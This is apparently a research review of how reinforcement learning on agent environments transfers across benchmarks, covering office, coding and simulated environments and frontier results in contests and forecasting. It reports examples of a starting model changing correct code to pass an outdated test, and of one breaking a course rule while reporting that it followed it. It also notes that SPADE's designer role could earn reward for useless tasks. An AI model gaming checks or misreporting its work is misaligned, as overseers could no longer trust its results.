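| Benchmark | Type of work | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 held-out office tasks | Same collection as training | 10.0 | 27.5 | +17.5 |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks across many applications | 22.2 | 31.8 | +9.6 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service conversations | 54.8 | 60.1 | +5.3 |
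| BFCL-V4 | Calling software functions | 55.7 | 59.2 | +3.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Issues in real code repositories | 20.5 | 26.3 | +5.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Hard command-line tasks | 44.9 | 47.7 | +2.8 |

The average gain on the five outside benchmarks is 5.4 points. Dividing this by the held-in gain of 17.5 points gives a transfer ratio of 0.31, about four times the ratio for Xi and colleagues' agents. This ratio is rough because the held-in gain was measured on only 40 tasks, of which the model solved 4 before training and 11 after.

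SWE-Bench Pro provides the best evidence of transfer to a new domain. The trained model solved about 192 of its 731 tasks, up from about 150 before training. Ritchie and colleagues count 77 tasks that only the trained model solved, which implies that it also failed about 35 that the starting model had solved. Luck in individual attempts would rarely produce a net gain of 42 tasks, although a second training run might have given a different result. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2 was only two or three tasks.

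Toolathlon is a less independent test than it appears. Mehta and colleagues disclose that it inspired the training collection, which reused some of its tool servers. Surge AI calls the collection "Enterprise Agents: Toolathlon". The training tasks also included terminal work, so the model had practised with one of a programmer's main tools, though not on programming tasks.

### How the trained model worked differently

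Ritchie and colleagues compared attempts at the same task before and after training, and described improvements in four behaviours:

- choosing immediate goals that serve the whole task
- gathering the relevant information and keeping track of it
- sticking to the original requirements while fixing a local problem
- checking that the work is actually complete

One SWE-Bench Pro task was to change a PowerShell parser so that it decoded escaped characters but preserved control characters such as line breaks. The starting model first wrote correct code, then encountered an old test that required the parser to remove a final line break, and changed the code to pass it. The trained model identified the test as reflecting the old behaviour and kept the line break.

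The starting model made a similar mistake in an office task that required planning a schedule with only second-year courses. It correctly ruled out a first-year statistics course, but later added it while fixing an overloaded semester and reported that the schedule followed the rule. The trained model chose a valid course and moved another to reduce the load.

These examples show how the trained model succeeded, but not how often the behaviours changed. The researchers took them from 103 tasks that the starting model failed and the trained model passed, so the trained model was bound to look better. They also worked out the four categories while reading the same cases.

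Across all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the share of attempts in which the model ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3% after training, and the average number of added lines fell from 416 to 112. The model looked things up about as often but reread less. Nothing in the reward referred to testing, so testing looks like a working habit that carried over from one domain to another.

More checking does not always help, however. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming model from the company Cognition that reinforcement learning had made prone to overthinking and to checking its own work excessively.

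### Low starting scores and a strong teacher

The office-trained model still scored below the figures that its developer, Qwen, reports for the starting model. The table compares those figures with Surge AI's measurements.

| Benchmark | Surge AI, before training | Surge AI, after training | Qwen, without this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-V4 | 55.7 | 59.2 | 72.2 |
| τ²-Bench | 54.8 | 60.1 | 79.5 |
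| Terminal-Bench 2 | 44.9 | 47.7 | 49.4 |

The difference may be even larger on SWE-Bench Pro. Alibaba Cloud reports 51.2 and 44.6 for two smaller models in the same family, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, while Surge AI measured 20.5 for the larger one.

Test conditions probably explain much of this. Surge AI's main evaluation used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, whereas Qwen recommends some randomness. The harnesses and benchmark settings may also have differed. Surge AI tested both versions of its model the same way, so the comparison between them is fair. But a model that scores far below its ability can improve by learning to cope with the test conditions, without getting better at software engineering.

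Greedy decoding is unlikely to explain all of the gains. When the researchers sampled four attempts with randomness, they still found gains of 4.5 to 10.2 points on the three tool-use benchmarks. They report no such check for SWE-Bench Pro, where it would matter most.

Some of the gains may also have come from the imitation stage. Kimi K2.6, the model that supplied the worked attempts, scores 58.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, according to Kili Technology, a data vendor. Its attempts at office tasks contained no programming lessons, but they may have shown how a strong programming model organizes long tasks.

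In its own account of the experiment, Surge AI attributes some of the improvement to reinforcement learning. In one task, the model had to read four library reports and write a list of changes to the catalogue. The starting model and a version trained only by imitation both collected the right evidence but never wrote the file. The version also trained with reinforcement learning finished the task and checked the result. The minimum reward for effort may have encouraged this, since the model received it for ending an attempt normally. Mehta and colleagues did not run the training without that reward, and they did not design the experiment to separate the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning.

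Some of what the model learned from the 363 tasks applied widely, but a second pass through them brought no improvement, and performance had fallen by the third. Mehta and colleagues suspect overfitting and suggest that more varied tasks would help more than additional passes.

### A single simulated company

CoreCraft is a clearer test of reinforcement learning, because its training had no imitation stage. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, simulated the customer support department of an online shop for computer parts. The environment has 23 tools and more than 2,500 records of things such as customers, orders, products and policies. A task might require finding an incompatible part in a customer's order, recommending a replacement and working out the new price.

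The researchers trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks using GRPO. A second language model graded each final response against a rubric written by experts, and the reward was the fraction of criteria met. After one pass, the model met every criterion on 36.8% of held-out CoreCraft tasks, up from 25.4%.

| Outside benchmark | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
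| BFCL, single function calls | 91.5 | 93.5 | +2.0 |
| BFCL, parallel function calls | 91.0 | 95.5 | +4.5 |
| τ²-Bench, retail | 68.7 | 76.1 | +7.4 |
| Toolathlon | 18.8 | 25.6 | +6.8 |

The average gain on outside benchmarks is 5.2 points, a transfer ratio of about 0.45. The choice of benchmarks makes transfer look somewhat better than it is. The largest gain was in retail customer service, which is close to the training domain, and Mehta and colleagues give no scores for the other parts of τ²-Bench, such as airlines and telecoms.

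Toolathlon is further from the training tasks. It covers 32 applications and includes jobs such as managing servers and grading coursework. The researchers ran all 108 tasks three times, and the gain of 6.8 points is about three times the standard deviation of the starting model's scores. The number of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 10 to 19. The model trained in only one environment, so this result counts against the view that training on many tasks in a single environment does little to improve performance in other environments.

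Mehta and colleagues attribute the transfer to the quality, diversity and realism of their environment. Their experiment can't support that explanation because they did not train a model on simpler or less realistic tasks for comparison. They leave such tests to future work. They also note that the trained model remained weak at monitoring and at tasks in the Notion app, and suggest that some abilities may need their own environments.

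### From coding tasks to other coding tasks

The largest gains came from an experiment in a single domain. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. The model had to change a real code repository in 1,000 tasks and produce something in a command-line environment, such as a working program or a set of results, in the other 700.

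The reward gave partial credit but did not let the model trade new features for broken old ones. For a repository task, the rule was

reward = requested checks passed / all requested checks, if every test of existing behaviour passes

reward = 0, if any test of existing behaviour fails

The command-line tasks had no tests of existing behaviour, so their reward was simply the fraction of checks passed.

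Suppose a task has 12 requested checks and 100 tests of existing behaviour, and the model makes four attempts (the experiment used eight). The table shows each attempt's advantage under this reward and under one given only for complete success.

| Requested checks passed | Existing tests passed | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with all-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 12 | 100 of 100 | 0.25 | −0.68 | −0.58 |
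| 11 of 12 | 100 of 100 | 0.92 | +0.88 | −0.58 |
| 12 of 12 | 99 of 100 | 0 | −1.27 | −0.58 |
| 12 of 12 | 100 of 100 | 1 | +1.07 | +1.73 |

With partial credit, training makes the second attempt more likely even though it missed one requirement. The third attempt did everything requested but broke something that used to work, so it gets the lowest advantage.

Partial credit also makes hard tasks useful, because a group of attempts with no complete success can still provide a signal if some attempts scored higher than others.

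After one pass, the model's scores rose on all six coding benchmarks the researchers tried. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the gain, in points.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Harness | Before | After | Interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | mini-swe-agent | 60.1 | 64.8 | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | mini-swe-agent | 31.0 | 43.4 | −0.2 to 24.4 |
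| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | Terminus 2 | 67.4 | 82.0 | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | mini-swe-agent | 1.4 | 12.1 | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | mini-swe-agent | 0.0 | 7.6 | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | Claude Code | 5.0 | 25.0 | −3.2 to 42.3 |

Half of the intervals include zero, but a pooled gain this large would have had a probability of less than 0.001 if training had made no difference. The researchers pooled five sets of tasks, counting Terminal-Bench 3 and its revision, Terminal-Bench 4, as one.

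The model trained in a simple loop based on mini-swe-agent, so two of the benchmarks also test it in unfamiliar harnesses. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it gained 14.6 points with Terminus 2, but this gain is less certain because the baseline is a published score from another tester. Scores can differ between testers. On DeepSWE, the researchers measured the starting model at 26.5%, while the published score was 31.0%. SWE-Marathon, which the model attempted through Claude Code, involves building complete software systems and allows up to 10 hours for some of them. No training task was nearly as long, yet the model completed five of the 20 projects, up from one. This is promising, but five completed projects are too few to show how well skills from shorter tasks carry over to long projects.

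These results show transfer to new tasks, harnesses and project lengths within coding, but they provide no evidence about transfer to law or accounting. The training tasks have the same two formats as SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, though the researchers found no overlap with the benchmarks' tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.7 Code* describes the starting model as built for long coding projects, so the 1,700 tasks refined a model that already specialized in coding.

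The starting model's failures suggest that it already had much of the skill that training refined. In the researchers' own DeepSWE run, the median failed attempt already passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one task with 20 requirements, the starting model built nearly all of a feature but put two functions in the wrong place. It failed 16 of 137 tests, while the trained model passed them all.

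Some of the improved habits also worked in unfamiliar subjects. One SWE-Marathon project required a program to decompress Zstandard files, but the model had no sample files or existing program to test against. The trained model first wrote a compressor, then used it to produce test files. None of its training tasks had involved compression. Even with the extra checking, its median number of steps on DeepSWE fell from 150 to 98. The CoreCraft model's average number of turns on Toolathlon, however, rose from 28 to 33.

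### Missing comparisons

None of the three experiments compared its collection with a different one of the same size. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that the same amount of software training might have raised SWE-Bench Pro scores more efficiently than office work did. Without such a comparison, it is also unclear whether the content of the office tasks mattered or whether almost any long tasks would have had the same effect. The reward may also matter less than it seems, since Che and colleagues' model got better at household tasks even when a coin flip decided its rewards.

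Comparing the experiments with one another can't fill this gap. On SWE-Bench Pro, training on 363 office tasks added 5.8 points and training on 1,700 coding tasks added 4.7, but the model trained on coding tasks started almost 40 points higher, where gains may be harder to achieve. Each paper also reports only one training run, so none shows how much the scores would vary between runs.

Independent evidence supports the coding result best, since Du and colleagues' model also improved on repositories it had not trained on. The evidence on broader transfer is less favourable. Zhang, Liu and colleagues' largest model barely improved at function calling outside its five training environments, and *Nemotron 3 Super* reports severe losses from training in only one environment, the opposite of the CoreCraft result.

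Lighter training may explain some of the disagreement. All three Surge AI models went through their tasks once. The office and coding experiments also used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed, trains a small set of additional ones, and tends to cause less forgetting.

The starting models may matter even more. Qwen describes its own reinforcement learning as "scaled across million-agent environments", so the model in the office experiment had already practised many kinds of agent work. A few hundred tasks can apparently improve how such a model uses its skills in other domains. Testing whether they could do so without the earlier, broader training would require using the same 363 tasks to train a model that had no previous agent training.

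## How performance grows as more environments are added

Surge AI trained each of its models on one collection of tasks, so its experiments cannot show what more collections would have added. A more direct test is to train copies of one model on different numbers of environments and compare them on tasks none of them trained on. Four research groups did this in 2025 and 2026, and all found that more environments helped. However, other factors often changed along with the number of environments.

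### More attempts, more tasks or more environments

Zhang and colleagues separate three practices that developers often call "environment scaling". Trajectory scaling adds attempts at the same tasks, and task scaling adds tasks under the same rules. They reserve "environment scaling" for adding environments with different rules of interaction, such as a hotel-booking system in which a reservation lapses unless the agent confirms it. New environments also bring new tasks and attempts.

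Zhang and colleagues also propose a way to check whether two environments really differ. Agents act in both for a fixed number of steps, and the researcher compares the resulting records of actions, observations and feedback:

difference = largest distance, over all the agents tried, between P(records in A) and P(records in B)

If the difference is zero, those agents cannot tell the environments apart, even if the environments share no code. The check is better at finding environments that are effectively duplicates than at measuring useful variety, because just renaming every tool would also change the records.

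### Four experiments

The environments in *RLVE* are puzzles that a model solves in a single answer. The other three experiments come from *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), *Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) and *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Their environments are simulated software with tools that an agent calls over several turns.

| Experiment | Training environments | Model sizes | Test | Result |
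|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RLVE* | 1, 4, 16, 256 | 1.5B and 7B | 50 held-out puzzle environments | Higher with larger sets |
| Wang and colleagues | 10, 100, 526 | 4B | Three tool-use benchmarks | Severe losses at 10, large gains by 100, further gains by 526 |
| Dong and colleagues | 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000, 1,978 | 8B | Parts of three tool-use benchmarks | Average up from 18.4 to 38.5, more slowly after 500 |
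| Xu and colleagues | 50, 75, 85 | 1.7B, 4B and 8B | Multi-turn function calls | Higher with larger sets |

*RLVE* has the best controls. Its researchers wrote 400 environments by hand, including sorting lists, Sudoku and finding integrals. Each one makes its problems harder once the model gets 90% right at the current level. The researchers set aside 50 environments at random for testing and trained four models on nested sets of the others, with the same training setup each time. Even a single environment can generate unlimited problems, so the larger sets did not help simply by supplying more data. Because the test environments came from the same collection, the result shows that practising more kinds of puzzle helps a model with new puzzles, but not how the model would do in unfamiliar software.

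Some of the improvement also appears to carry over to ordinary benchmarks. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on all 400 environments after it had stopped improving on a varied set of about 136,000 problems. Its average score on six benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 points. Continuing with the old problems added only 0.49 points, despite using more than three times the compute. Part of this advantage may come from the adjustable difficulty, since training on 256 environments with a fixed range of difficulty worked consistently less well.

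Dong and colleagues cover the widest range. Their model's average score more than doubled, with marked gains between 10 and 100 environments and between 100 and 500. Web search accounted for about half of the total gain, rising from 7.0 to 47.0. The curve also leaves out some tests on which the finished model did not improve. Its score stayed at 4.0 on browser tasks and fell from 90.2 to 83.3 on one set of single function calls.

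Xu and colleagues report diminishing returns because going from 75 to 85 environments helped less than going from 50 to 75. But the second step added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first, so its gain would be 40% as large even if every environment were equally useful. On a logarithmic curve it would be 31% as large, since log(85/75) / log(75/50) = 0.31. A smaller second gain is therefore consistent with both constant and diminishing returns.

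### Extending a curve tenfold

Whether building environments remains worthwhile depends on what happens beyond the largest number tested. Plotted on an ordinary axis, Dong and colleagues' curve starts at 18.4, rises steeply to about 500 environments and then more gently to 38.5 at 1,978. At least two formulas give that shape:

logarithmic: score = 18.4 + 4.37 × ln(1 + n/20)

saturating: score = 18.4 + 22.1 × n / (n + 200)

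Here n is the number of environments. Both curves pass through the two published averages. The constants 20 and 200 are illustrative, chosen to reproduce the steep rise and the later slowdown.

| Environments | Logarithmic | Saturating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| 100 | 26.2 | 25.8 |
| 500 | 32.6 | 34.2 |
| 1,978 | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| 19,780 | 48.5 | 40.3 |

Within the tested range, the logarithmic and saturating curves never differ by more than two points, which is well within the variation one might expect between training runs. With ten times as many environments, they differ by more than eight. On the logarithmic curve, the extra 17,800 environments add 10 points, or one point per 1,780 environments, compared with one per 98 for the first 1,978. On the saturating curve, they add less than 2 points, and the score never exceeds 40.5 however many environments are added.

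In instruction tuning, performance grew logarithmically with the number of tasks up to about 1,800, so the same pattern is plausible for reinforcement learning environments. But the existing data would be little help to a developer deciding whether to build 20,000 environments of this kind.

### What else changed with the number

A set with more environments usually also has more tasks. Wang and colleagues trained on 3,315 tasks in 526 environments, or about six per environment. At that rate, 10 environments would have only about 63 tasks. A full run of 96 steps, with 64 tasks per step, would go through those 63 tasks almost 100 times, compared with less than twice for the full set. The severe losses after training on 10 environments may therefore come from repeating so few tasks, and 10 environments with 300 tasks each might have done much better.

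Imitation training can also make adding environments look more effective than it is. Before reinforcement learning, Dong and colleagues trained their models to imitate 40,000 attempts by a stronger model. The score they plot at zero environments matches the original model's score before this imitation, so the total gain of 20.1 points includes any effect of imitation.

The format of the test matters even more. Three groups tested Qwen3-8B before and after Wang and colleagues trained it on 526 environments, and got very different results.

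| Tested by | Single function calls, before | After | Customer service, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 59.6 | 80.4 | 26.4 | 33.5 |
| Dong and colleagues | 90.2 | 90.2 | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Xu and colleagues | 84.3 | 84.8 | 32.3 | 28.4 |

(Xu and colleagues' figures for function calls cover a broader set.) Wang and colleagues had the model reach every function through two general-purpose tools, one that lists the available functions and one that calls them. The original model did badly with this setup, and much of the 20.8-point gain probably came from learning to use it. When others tested the same model with a more familiar format, the gain on single calls almost disappeared. On customer service tasks, one outside group found a similar gain, but the other found a loss.

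Finally, the training environments may resemble the benchmark. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (Fang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentScaler, which sorted more than 30,000 software functions into over 1,000 domains, each with its own simulated database. Training on successful attempts in these domains raised Qwen3-8B's score on telecoms customer service tasks from 23.5 to 45.4. On another tool-use benchmark, ACEBench, its overall score rose only from 65.9 to 67.4. The researchers also generated databases for domains in an earlier version of the customer service benchmark, and these closely matched the official ones, so some of the test may have been familiar to the model. The model learned by imitation, so its gains are not evidence about reinforcement learning.

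### Environments written by language models

Producing thousands of environments by hand would be slow, so most of these projects have language models write them. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes systems that turn existing code repositories into environments by assigning separate agents to set up the software, write the tests and describe the problem. Another system has an agent break a working computer setup for the next agent to repair.

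*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a developer's report on a large open model, describes how an agent can build an environment from little more than a category such as trip planning:

1. The agent finds or generates data on cities, hotels, restaurants and attractions, and stores them in a database.
2. It writes tools for using the data, such as one that lists all the hotels in a city.
3. It writes a simple task together with a solution and a program that checks answers. The solution may use only the tools, so it cannot read the database directly.
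4. If the solution fails the check, the agent corrects one or the other.
5. It makes the task harder step by step, adding tools where necessary.

One resulting task asks for a three-day itinerary with no repeated cities, hotels or restaurants, in which the price of the second night's hotel determines how much the traveller may spend on meals. Such a plan is hard to find but easy to check. The developers discarded every task that their model failed in all 100 attempts. This left 1,827 environments containing 4,417 tasks, about 5% of the roughly 85,000 agent tasks they list. Most of the others involved real search engines and real code. The finished model did well on tool-use benchmarks set in environments it had not trained in, but its scores cannot show how much the synthetic tasks contributed.

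Wang and colleagues' method starts from 100 popular website names and produces environments that average 35 tools and almost 2,000 lines of code, for about 57 cents each. If a piece of code fails to run, the model receives the error and tries again, up to five times.

An environment's code can run and still contain bugs. When two language models inspected 100 of these environments, one found bugs in 74% and the other in 83%. Most bugs affected only a few tools or unusual inputs, but they made 12% to 14% of the tasks impossible. In EnvScaler, a competing set of 191 environments, about half of the tasks were impossible. If an impossible task also has a faulty grader, training may reward the wrong behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that neither a checking program nor a language model was enough by itself to grade tasks. Their 8B model scored 60.0 on function calling when a program graded its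 training attempts, 55.5 when a language model did, and 65.9 when the language model could also see the program's findings.

The *RLVE* researchers also tried having language models write environments, but went back to writing them by hand because the models produced ambiguous instructions, unreliable problem generators and checks that failed on unexpected answers. The models struggled most with problems that are much easier to check than to solve, which are the most useful kind for training a model beyond what its teachers can do. That was in 2025, and the models that write environments have improved since. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced GPT-5, the share of Wang and colleagues' environments whose code ran successfully rose from 87% to 99%, but the share with bugs did not fall.

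### Environments that adapt to the model

A model eventually masters a fixed set of environments and stops learning from it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, have a single model write new environments as it learns. In one role it writes a program that sets up a situation, responds to actions and awards a score, along with a hint. In the other role it attempts the task several times with the hint and several times without. The designer's reward is

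reward = average score with the hint − average score without it

If seven of eight attempts succeed with the hint and two of eight without it, the designer earns 0.875 − 0.25 = 0.625. The designer earns nothing for an impossible task, since the hint does not help, or for a task that the model always solves. It therefore learns to write tasks just beyond the model's current ability. Both roles use the same weights, which training updates for each role.

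With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE beat the strongest method with fixed environments by an average of 5.3 points on eight held-out benchmarks in mathematics, science, code and reasoning. The fixed environments in the comparison included those from *RLVE*. In a separate experiment on tool use, the same model gained 5.7 points on multi-turn function calls and 13.9 on a test of agent tasks.

SPADE depends on material from outside the model, because self-play alone cannot produce problems beyond what the model knows and tends to amplify the model's errors. It gives the designer documents from a large pretraining collection and a memory of earlier environments, both of which proved critical to its success. In principle, the designer can still earn nearly the full reward for a task that teaches nothing, such as guessing a random number that the hint reveals. Checks on the environments have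 to catch such cases.

Dong and colleagues use a simpler method to adapt training tasks to the model. They test a trained model in a sample of environments, have another model diagnose its failures, and generate more tasks that target its weaknesses. On database tasks, their 14B model's score rose from 29.5 to 36.3 after one round and to 38.1 after a second. They did not compare these gains with those from adding the same number of untargeted tasks.

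### Environments simulated by a model

A language model can replace the working program in an environment by reading the agent's commands and writing what the software would have returned. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to generate 6,800 environments with 73,883 tools. Training models on recorded attempts in these environments improved their performance on several tool-use benchmarks, including some with real software.

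*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model built specifically for simulation and trained on over 10 million recorded interactions from seven domains, including terminals, web search and phone apps. Its developers used it to simulate OpenClaw, a personal-assistant platform that was not in its training data. They took starting states and user requests from a small pool of real sessions. They then varied the details of the states and rephrased and combined the requests to produce 4,000 simulated environments, each with a grading rubric. A separate agent model with 35 billion parameters practised in these simulations.

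| Agent model | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Trained with a general model as simulator | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Trained with Qwen-AgentWorld as simulator | 69.7 | 55.0 |

The quality of the simulator made most of the difference, since using a general model as the simulator produced almost no gain. The experiment cannot show how much the number of environments mattered, because it did not compare, say, 400 environments with 4,000.

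Simulation fails when the simulator lacks the information it needs to respond accurately. In a second experiment, on tasks that span many applications, ordinary simulated practice lowered the agent's score on Toolathlon from 32.4 to 31.5. The developers then gave the simulator details of the hidden state, such as database contents and permissions, and told it when to return errors or incomplete results. With these additions, the score rose to 36.1. On the MCPMark benchmark, it rose from 21.5 to 33.8, but two of the benchmark's six parts, GitHub and browser tasks, did not improve.

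Web search is especially hard to simulate, because the simulator may invent facts that the agent later treats as true. Qwen's developers avoided this by setting the searches in fictional worlds, such as one in which 430 people have moved to Mars. They also told the simulator never to give a full answer in the search results, so the agent had to open the pages. This agent scored 50.3 on a test with real searches, compared with 45.6 for one trained with a real search engine. The advantage may come from the withheld answers rather than from simulation, since a developer could also shorten the results of a real search engine.

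Where someone can write a program to run an environment, that still seems better than simulating it with a language model. Wang and colleagues trained agents on the same tasks and tools, with either working code or GPT-5 simulating the responses. The 8B model started at 53.8 on function calling and scored 65.9 after training with code, but 52.5 after training with the simulator. Simulation also requires a call to a language model at every step.

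Models that learn to predict how environments respond may need to practise in fewer of them. Qwen's developers trained a 35B model only to make these predictions, with no tool calls or multi-turn tasks. It then did better as an agent, including in domains this training did not cover. Its score rose from 53.6 to 64.9 on Claw-Eval and from 62.3 to 71.3 on function calling.

Skill at prediction also carried over between domains much more than skill at acting usually does. After reinforcement learning on terminal sessions alone, a model's prediction score rose by 14.2 points for terminals and by an average of 9.4 points for software engineering, web search and other tools. The transfer ratio was therefore 0.66, compared with about 0.08 for Xi and colleagues' agents. But the gains in the other domains appeared within the first 10 training steps, so part of them may come from learning what a prediction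 should look like.

### How much of the generated variety is real

Wang and colleagues checked their 1,000 environments for repetition. As the collection grew, new environments differed in meaning from existing ones about as much as earlier additions had, and they kept adding new topics. They found no duplicated functions across environments and almost no overlap in tool names. By these measures the environments are varied, but the measures compare text and code rather than what an agent has to do.

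In that respect the environments are much more alike. Each is a database that the agent reads and changes through tools, with the login already done and no screen to click on. The researchers excluded sites that mainly offer information. An agent that learns to look up a record, check a condition and update another record has learned most of what it would need for a shop, a gym or a travel agency built this way. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' own tests, in which the 8B model gained 26.7 points on the simplest function-calling tasks and only 1.1 on the hardest.

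Other collections have similar limits. Qwen's 4,000 simulated environments vary the starting state and the request but not the underlying workflow, so by Zhang and colleagues' definition many of them count as new tasks on one platform. In SPADE, the agent always sees the complete state of its environment, but in real software, much of the difficulty is finding out what has changed.

The number of environments is a poor guide to their value. Xu and colleagues tested three versions of a 4B model, each trained on a different collection of environments. Each version's overall score is its average over four tool-use benchmarks.

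| Collection | Environments | Tasks | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 0 | 24.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | 526 | 3,315 | 25.5 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 29.6 |
| Xu and colleagues | 85 | 2,575 | 30.8 |

The smallest collection gave the best result and the largest gave the worst. Xu and colleagues credit careful checking and more natural requests, in which users leave out details that an agent can work out. But their model and EnvScaler's also learned by imitation, while Wang and colleagues used only reinforcement learning. Without the imitation stage, Xu and colleagues' model, trained on 85 environments, did about as well on multi-turn function calls as Wang and colleagues' model, trained on 526 (41.4 against 40.8).

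## What the uneven abilities of frontier models show

The leading AI companies do not publish lists of the environments their strongest models trained in, so outsiders cannot tell which tasks were new to a model or calculate its transfer ratio. They can only look at how well the finished model does in each field and try to infer how far its training carried over.

If transfer is narrow, a model should be better at tasks that are easy to grade, such as mathematics, than at work that only an expert can judge, because developers can give it the most practice on tasks that are easy to grade. If transfer is broad, many fields should improve together, including those that are hard to grade. The frontier models of 2026 fit both predictions to some extent.

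### General models in contests

Programming contests provide an early comparison between a specialized model and a general one. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a version of OpenAI's o1 with extra reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. It competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics using a hand-designed procedure for selecting submissions. For each part of a problem, the system generated 10,000 programs, grouped those that gave the same outputs on test inputs, and ranked the groups to choose up to 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a general model with more reinforcement learning and no such procedure. The table also shows ratings in simulated contests from Codeforces, a competition website.

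| System | Codeforces rating | Olympiad score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | not reported |
| o1-ioi, without the selection procedure | 1807 | 156 (average for 50 submissions chosen at random) |
| o1-ioi, with the selection procedure | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

The general model won easily and scored above the olympiad's gold-medal threshold of about 360. It had also learned to check its work by writing a slow, simple program and comparing that program's answers with those of the fast one.

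This result shows that more training can replace strategies designed by hand. It provides little evidence about transfer, because o3's training almost certainly included many programming problems. The extra programming practice had added only 134 points to o1's rating, while the selection procedure had added 407, so o3 mainly outperformed the selection procedure. Specialization can still help. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a model and procedure built for the 2026 olympiad that surpassed the highest human score.

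Results from the mathematics olympiad are similarly hard to interpret. AI models reached gold-medal level in 2025 but all failed the sixth problem, and a year later several systems had perfect scores, according to Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026). OpenAI described its 2025 entry as a general-purpose reasoning model, not a system built for the contest. The olympiad requires written proofs, which are harder to grade than numerical answers, so the result suggests the model's abilities extended beyond problems with short answers. But a general-purpose model may still have been trained extensively on writing proofs.

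### Forecasting

Predicting elections or petrol prices looks much less like mathematics. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of its ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which are language models with software for searching the news and combining predictions. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

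Both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred, so a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots averaged −20.03 per question in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26 for summer 2026, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. At −20.03, the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did, for example 49% when the professionals gave it 60%. At −0.26, they gave it 99.7% as much.

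Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot that summer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also describes a closing gap between models and superforecasters on a second benchmark.

The models may have practised forecasting directly, so such a large gain in an apparently distant field is weaker evidence of broad transfer than it seems. A developer can take questions that have already resolved, show the model only older news and score its probabilities automatically. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of this practice the models have had.

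Better software around the model also helped. Metaculus runs its own simple bots, which have used much the same prompt since 2024. The best of them came second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but 18th out of 173 in spring 2026, when bots with more elaborate harnesses had moved ahead. Models also did better with more reasoning per question: the higher reasoning setting scored better in all eight pairs that Metaculus tested, and GPT-5.1's score rose from 4.6 to 11.3.

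### Correct proofs with weak explanations

Mathematics is the clearest example of AI models excelling at work that is easy to grade, since a computer can check every step of a formal proof. According to Planned Obsolescence, AI agents had found formally checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions by August 2026. That autumn, AI solved some of the field's most famous open problems.

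Models' mathematical writing has lagged behind their problem solving. First Proof (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems and 24 hours without human help. Thirty experts graded the solutions for correctness, clarity and credit to earlier work. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved seven problems, and ProofCouncil, a harness built around the same model, solved nine. Only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores, as reviewers found the writing generally weak.

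This comparison is more informative than most because only the quality being judged changes, while the model, subject and problems stay the same. The result fits narrow transfer, since a correctness check does not reward good explanations. But ProofCouncil raised the number of adequately cited solutions from four to seven without changing the model, so part of the weakness came from how the model used its abilities rather than from a missing skill.

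METR, an organisation that tests AI models, mentions a similar result for software in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of with an automatic check. But judging the whole work adds requirements, so it would lower people's scores too. To measure how much of the drop is specific to models, researchers would need to grade human work both ways.

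### Code that a maintainer would accept

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether a model's code is good enough to merge into a real project. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. The grading criteria include unstated requirements, such as following the project's conventions or fixing a second instance of the same bug. When Cognition released the benchmark in October, the best model scored 45.5%.

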